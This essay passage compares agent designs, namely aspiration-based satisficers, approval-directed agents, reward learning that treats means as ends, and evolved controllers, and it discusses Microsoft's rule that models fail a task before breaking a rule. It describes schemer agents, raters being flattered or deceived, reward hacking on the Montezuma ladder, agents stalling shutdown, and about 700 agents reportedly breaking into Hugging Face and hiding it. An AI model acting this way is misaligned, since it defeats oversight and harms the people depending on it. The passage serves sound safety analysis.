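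The SatisfIA project, a group of researchers working on agents that don't maximise, starts from this choice. In its simplest design, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, which the group calls an aspiration. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. If the target lies between them, it can always be met, because the agent can mix a course of action that would fall short with one that would overshoot:

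p = (target − low) / (high − low)

Here p is the probability of taking the high course. If the low course gives 2 on average, the high course gives 6 and the target is 3, the agent takes the high course a quarter of the time. After each step it sets a new target for the remaining steps, so that the expected total stays the same. The group has proved that the method works if the agent's model of the world is correct.

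Their example is a shopper who wants apples. The shopper always reaches the market in time by walking, but only two times in three by public transport. The market sells packs of three, and the shopper can buy one or two. Suppose the target is three apples. Walking and buying one pack brings home three every time. Taking public transport and tossing a coin between one pack and two also gives an average of three, since 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, but the shopper comes home with none, three or six equally often. Maximising usually leaves one best policy, or a few that hardly differ, but many policies can meet a target, so the designers can tell the agent to prefer those with less variable results or less effect on the rest of the world.

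Those extra preferences are essential. In an example from the SatisfIA project, an agent has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. Without them, it could meet the target in expectation by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

In the bakery, the design removes the incentive to rent more ovens if the aspiration is a success probability of exactly 0.99, because a backup would raise the probability above that target. But the group assumes that engineers write the decision rule themselves and keep it separate from the model of the world. This excludes single large networks that learn both together, as most of today's language-model agents do. If engineers trained one of these agents to hit targets, they would again have to find out what it had learned to pursue.

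### Judging one action at a time

In 2014, Christiano proposed another alternative, an "approval-directed" agent. The agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It repeats this process each time it chooses an action.

The bakery's owner would approve of an order for 60 kilograms of flour and disapprove of a contract for fifty ovens, so the agent orders the flour. She may approve because she foresees that the order will lead to bread in the morning, but the agent needs only a good estimate of her opinion. She would presumably disapprove of an attempt to disable the off switch, so the agent has no reason to try. If it misjudges her opinion, it may do something foolish, but it has no distant goal that gives it a reason to resist correction.

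If the agent maximised the rating that its owner will actually give tomorrow, it could gain by flattering or deceiving her tonight. It would have less incentive to do this if it used a prediction of what she would think on careful reflection, because nothing that happens to her tonight changes what is being predicted. The agent would still be limited by her judgement. She might reject a brilliant plan because she couldn't follow it, or accept a harmful one because she couldn't see the danger. Christiano's answer was to let her consult other approval-directed agents while she judged.

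He also warned that training may produce goals anyway. If engineers search for a network whose actions win high ratings, they could find one that only estimates approval, or one like the schemer in the behavioral selection model, which would take approved actions only to serve a goal of its own.

### Means rewarded as if they were ends

Drives and ratings both speed up learning by giving an agent signals about its present situation, so it doesn't have to wait for a distant result. These signals are risky when the agent starts to pursue them for their own sake instead of the result they indicate.

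*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health. She makes the same choice in both cases, so an assistant that learns only from choices can easily mistake her means for her end.

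They show how much damage this can do with an environment that has just three states. In the "common" state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step and arrives at the "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the "terminal goal", where the reward is a large number M, after which it goes back to the common state. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns

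(100 − 1) / 102 = 0.97 per step.

The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step for ever.

Now suppose the designers use a reward that is correct except that it gives 5 at the instrumental goal, because getting there is a sign of progress. Staying there earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns (5 + 100) / 102 = 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal and never again collects the 100 that made it worth reaching.

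Much smaller errors have the same effect. The *value* of a state, unlike its reward, includes what is likely to follow. Being at the instrumental goal is worth about 97 more than being in the common state, because it leads to −1 and then 100, minus the 0.97 per step that the agent would have averaged anyway. If a faulty reward mixes 97 per cent of the true reward with 3 per cent of the value, then at the instrumental goal it is about 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94. Staying there earns 1.94 per step under the faulty reward, while the full cycle earns about 1.00. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed proportion of value in the mixture, however small, the agent ends up with a true reward of −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

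They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from people can produce the extreme case. A person compares short stretches of behaviour, and the program treats the one she prefers as having more immediate reward. But if she also considers what each stretch will lead to, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, the program learns the value of each state and uses it as if it were the reward.

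This failure occurred in a video game experiment that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. An agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward that another program had inferred from people's feedback. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high as the agent went up the ladder, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stopped. It kept receiving reward by staying there, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

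Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could go wrong in a similar way. A therapist treating compulsive handwashing might ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI learns from professional transcripts that resisting for a minute is good, and earns nothing more once the patient is cured, its best strategy could be to keep asking for one minute and never cure the patient. They also imagine an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If every step towards shutdown earns a reward, the agent has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

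The therapist and shutdown cases are hypothetical, and the theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to occupy. They leave a general theorem to later work.

The error is in the reward signal, so an agent designed on either account would be vulnerable to it. A planner would calculate that staying on the top rung brings the most reward, and a habit learner would grow more likely to stay there. A better signal can help. In 1999, Andrew Ng and two colleagues showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Their method rewards an agent for moving to a more promising state and takes the reward back if it retreats, so standing still on the ladder brings no reward. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward works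 in much the same way, because it rewards a reduction in hunger rather than being full.

Approval-directed agents also avoid the ladder problem if they use approval as Christiano intended. A person watching the game would approve of climbing the ladder and disapprove of standing at the top, so an agent that takes the best-rated action at each moment will climb and then move on. The problem returns if engineers treat approval as points to add up over time. Ho and colleagues, cited by Marklund and colleagues, found that people's feedback often expresses how good an action is, and that a learner that treats this feedback as immediate reward can settle in states that earn nothing.

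### Useful control without a stated objective

Shkolnikov proposes to remove part of the harness and give agents a drive of their own. The design borrows two terms from Freud but not his theory of the mind. A language model, the "ego", would work out how to do things, and a separate component, the "artificial id", would determine whether the agent should continue, stop or do something else. Shkolnikov has not built this combination. The experiment tests only whether a very small controller, with no stated objective, can develop useful behaviour.

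The controller steers a simulated body in a virtual Petri dish that contains two sources, one of them with food. It receives signals about the direction and strength of the sources, and in the worlds that test sensing it has only twenty adjustable numbers. A separate, weak command pushes the body towards a rough estimate of where the food is. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expires, a slightly altered copy of a living controller takes over its body. Controllers that keep their bodies near food last longer and so leave more copies, but none receives a score or an instruction to approach food.

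In the first world, the rough estimate was good enough to bring the body close to the food. The controllers evolved an almost constant backward push, instead of learning to steer by their senses as Shkolnikov had expected. The push kept the body too slow for its heading to change and, together with the guiding command, left it just inside the feeding area. A constant push that used no senses did equally well. A controller that Shkolnikov had built by hand to steer by its senses did better than either, so evolution had produced a solution that was easy to find but not the best available.

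Shkolnikov then let the estimate go out of date as the food moved, so that the trick no longer worked, and the controllers learned to use the local food signal. In three runs the bodies spent 68, 74 and 86 per cent of their time near food, compared with 3 per cent at the start and at most 41 per cent for any constant push. Shkolnikov also tested swapping left and right in the food signal halfway through. Frozen populations, which could no longer change, steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it, while those that kept evolving recovered in all three runs. When the food moved to the other source, evolving populations spent 54 to 80 per cent of their time near it, and frozen ones 17 to 43 per cent.

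These controllers fit the non-teleological account well. Each turns its current signals into movement by a fixed rule, and a population adjusts to a change only because some controllers last longer than others. A planner that learned where the food had gone could have changed course within its own lifetime.

The claim that nobody stated an objective needs qualifying. Shkolnikov acknowledges that survival acts as a standard of fitness for the whole population, and the experimenter decided that food would prolong life. The guiding command also contained a rough objective. The designer therefore still chooses what to reward, but does so by designing the environment instead of writing down a goal, and mistakes there may be harder to notice. The backward push, for example, fully satisfied the survival rule but was not what the designer wanted.

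The experiment shows that such control can evolve, but with only three runs of each kind and one simulated body, it can't show how often that would happen. For large agents, it is more useful as a warning than as a design to copy. If persistence determines what spreads, a safety rule that shortens an agent's life will tend to disappear. Shkolnikov lists this among the risks that the mechanism implies but the experiment did not test, and would keep an agent's permissions and strictest rules outside the part that adapts.

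### Failing a task before breaking a rule

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of such rules, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which requires its models to fail a task rather than break a rule. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. A Chinese account of a Reuters story, 凤凰网's *微软公布AI控制行为准则* (2026), adds that any breach counts as falling short of the standard, which is meant to address the fear that an AI will use dangerous means to complete a task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the subject had become urgent in July, when about 700 OpenAI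 agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face and some of them tried to hide what they had done.

The rule is consistent with much of what Soares says about long tasks. It lets a model keep looking for ways around obstacles, but requires it to give up at some of them.

This differs from a penalty for breaking rules. Suppose the bakery's agent gets 100 points for having the loaves ready and loses 10 if it rents an oven without permission. On an ordinary night, an extra oven raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999. That is worth only 0.9 points, so the agent obeys. If the bakery's own oven is broken, however, renting one without permission gives a 90 per cent chance of success. Breaking the rule is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 points, while obeying is worth nothing. The penalty therefore restrains the agent only when little is at stake. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent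 should not rent the oven on either night, and on the second it should tell the owner that there will be no bread.

The agent has to apply the rule to each action as it comes up. If it instead maximised the probability that it would never break a rule, it would have the same problem as in the ovens example. It could always make a future breach slightly less likely, perhaps by preventing anyone from giving it difficult work, and it would have a reason to gain whatever control that required. A capable planner may also look for actions that satisfy the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose, such as persuading a tired owner to sign a permit she hasn't read.

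Models also have to learn to follow a written code. Suleyman said that Microsoft would train its models on the code after a six-week public consultation, but alignment training often changes behaviour only in situations like those it covered. A model that learns to give up when an office task requires a password it is forbidden to use might still break into a server during a long programming task. To find out, Microsoft would have to test its models in settings unlike any they had trained on, with tasks they could finish only by breaking a rule, and count how often they reported failure instead.
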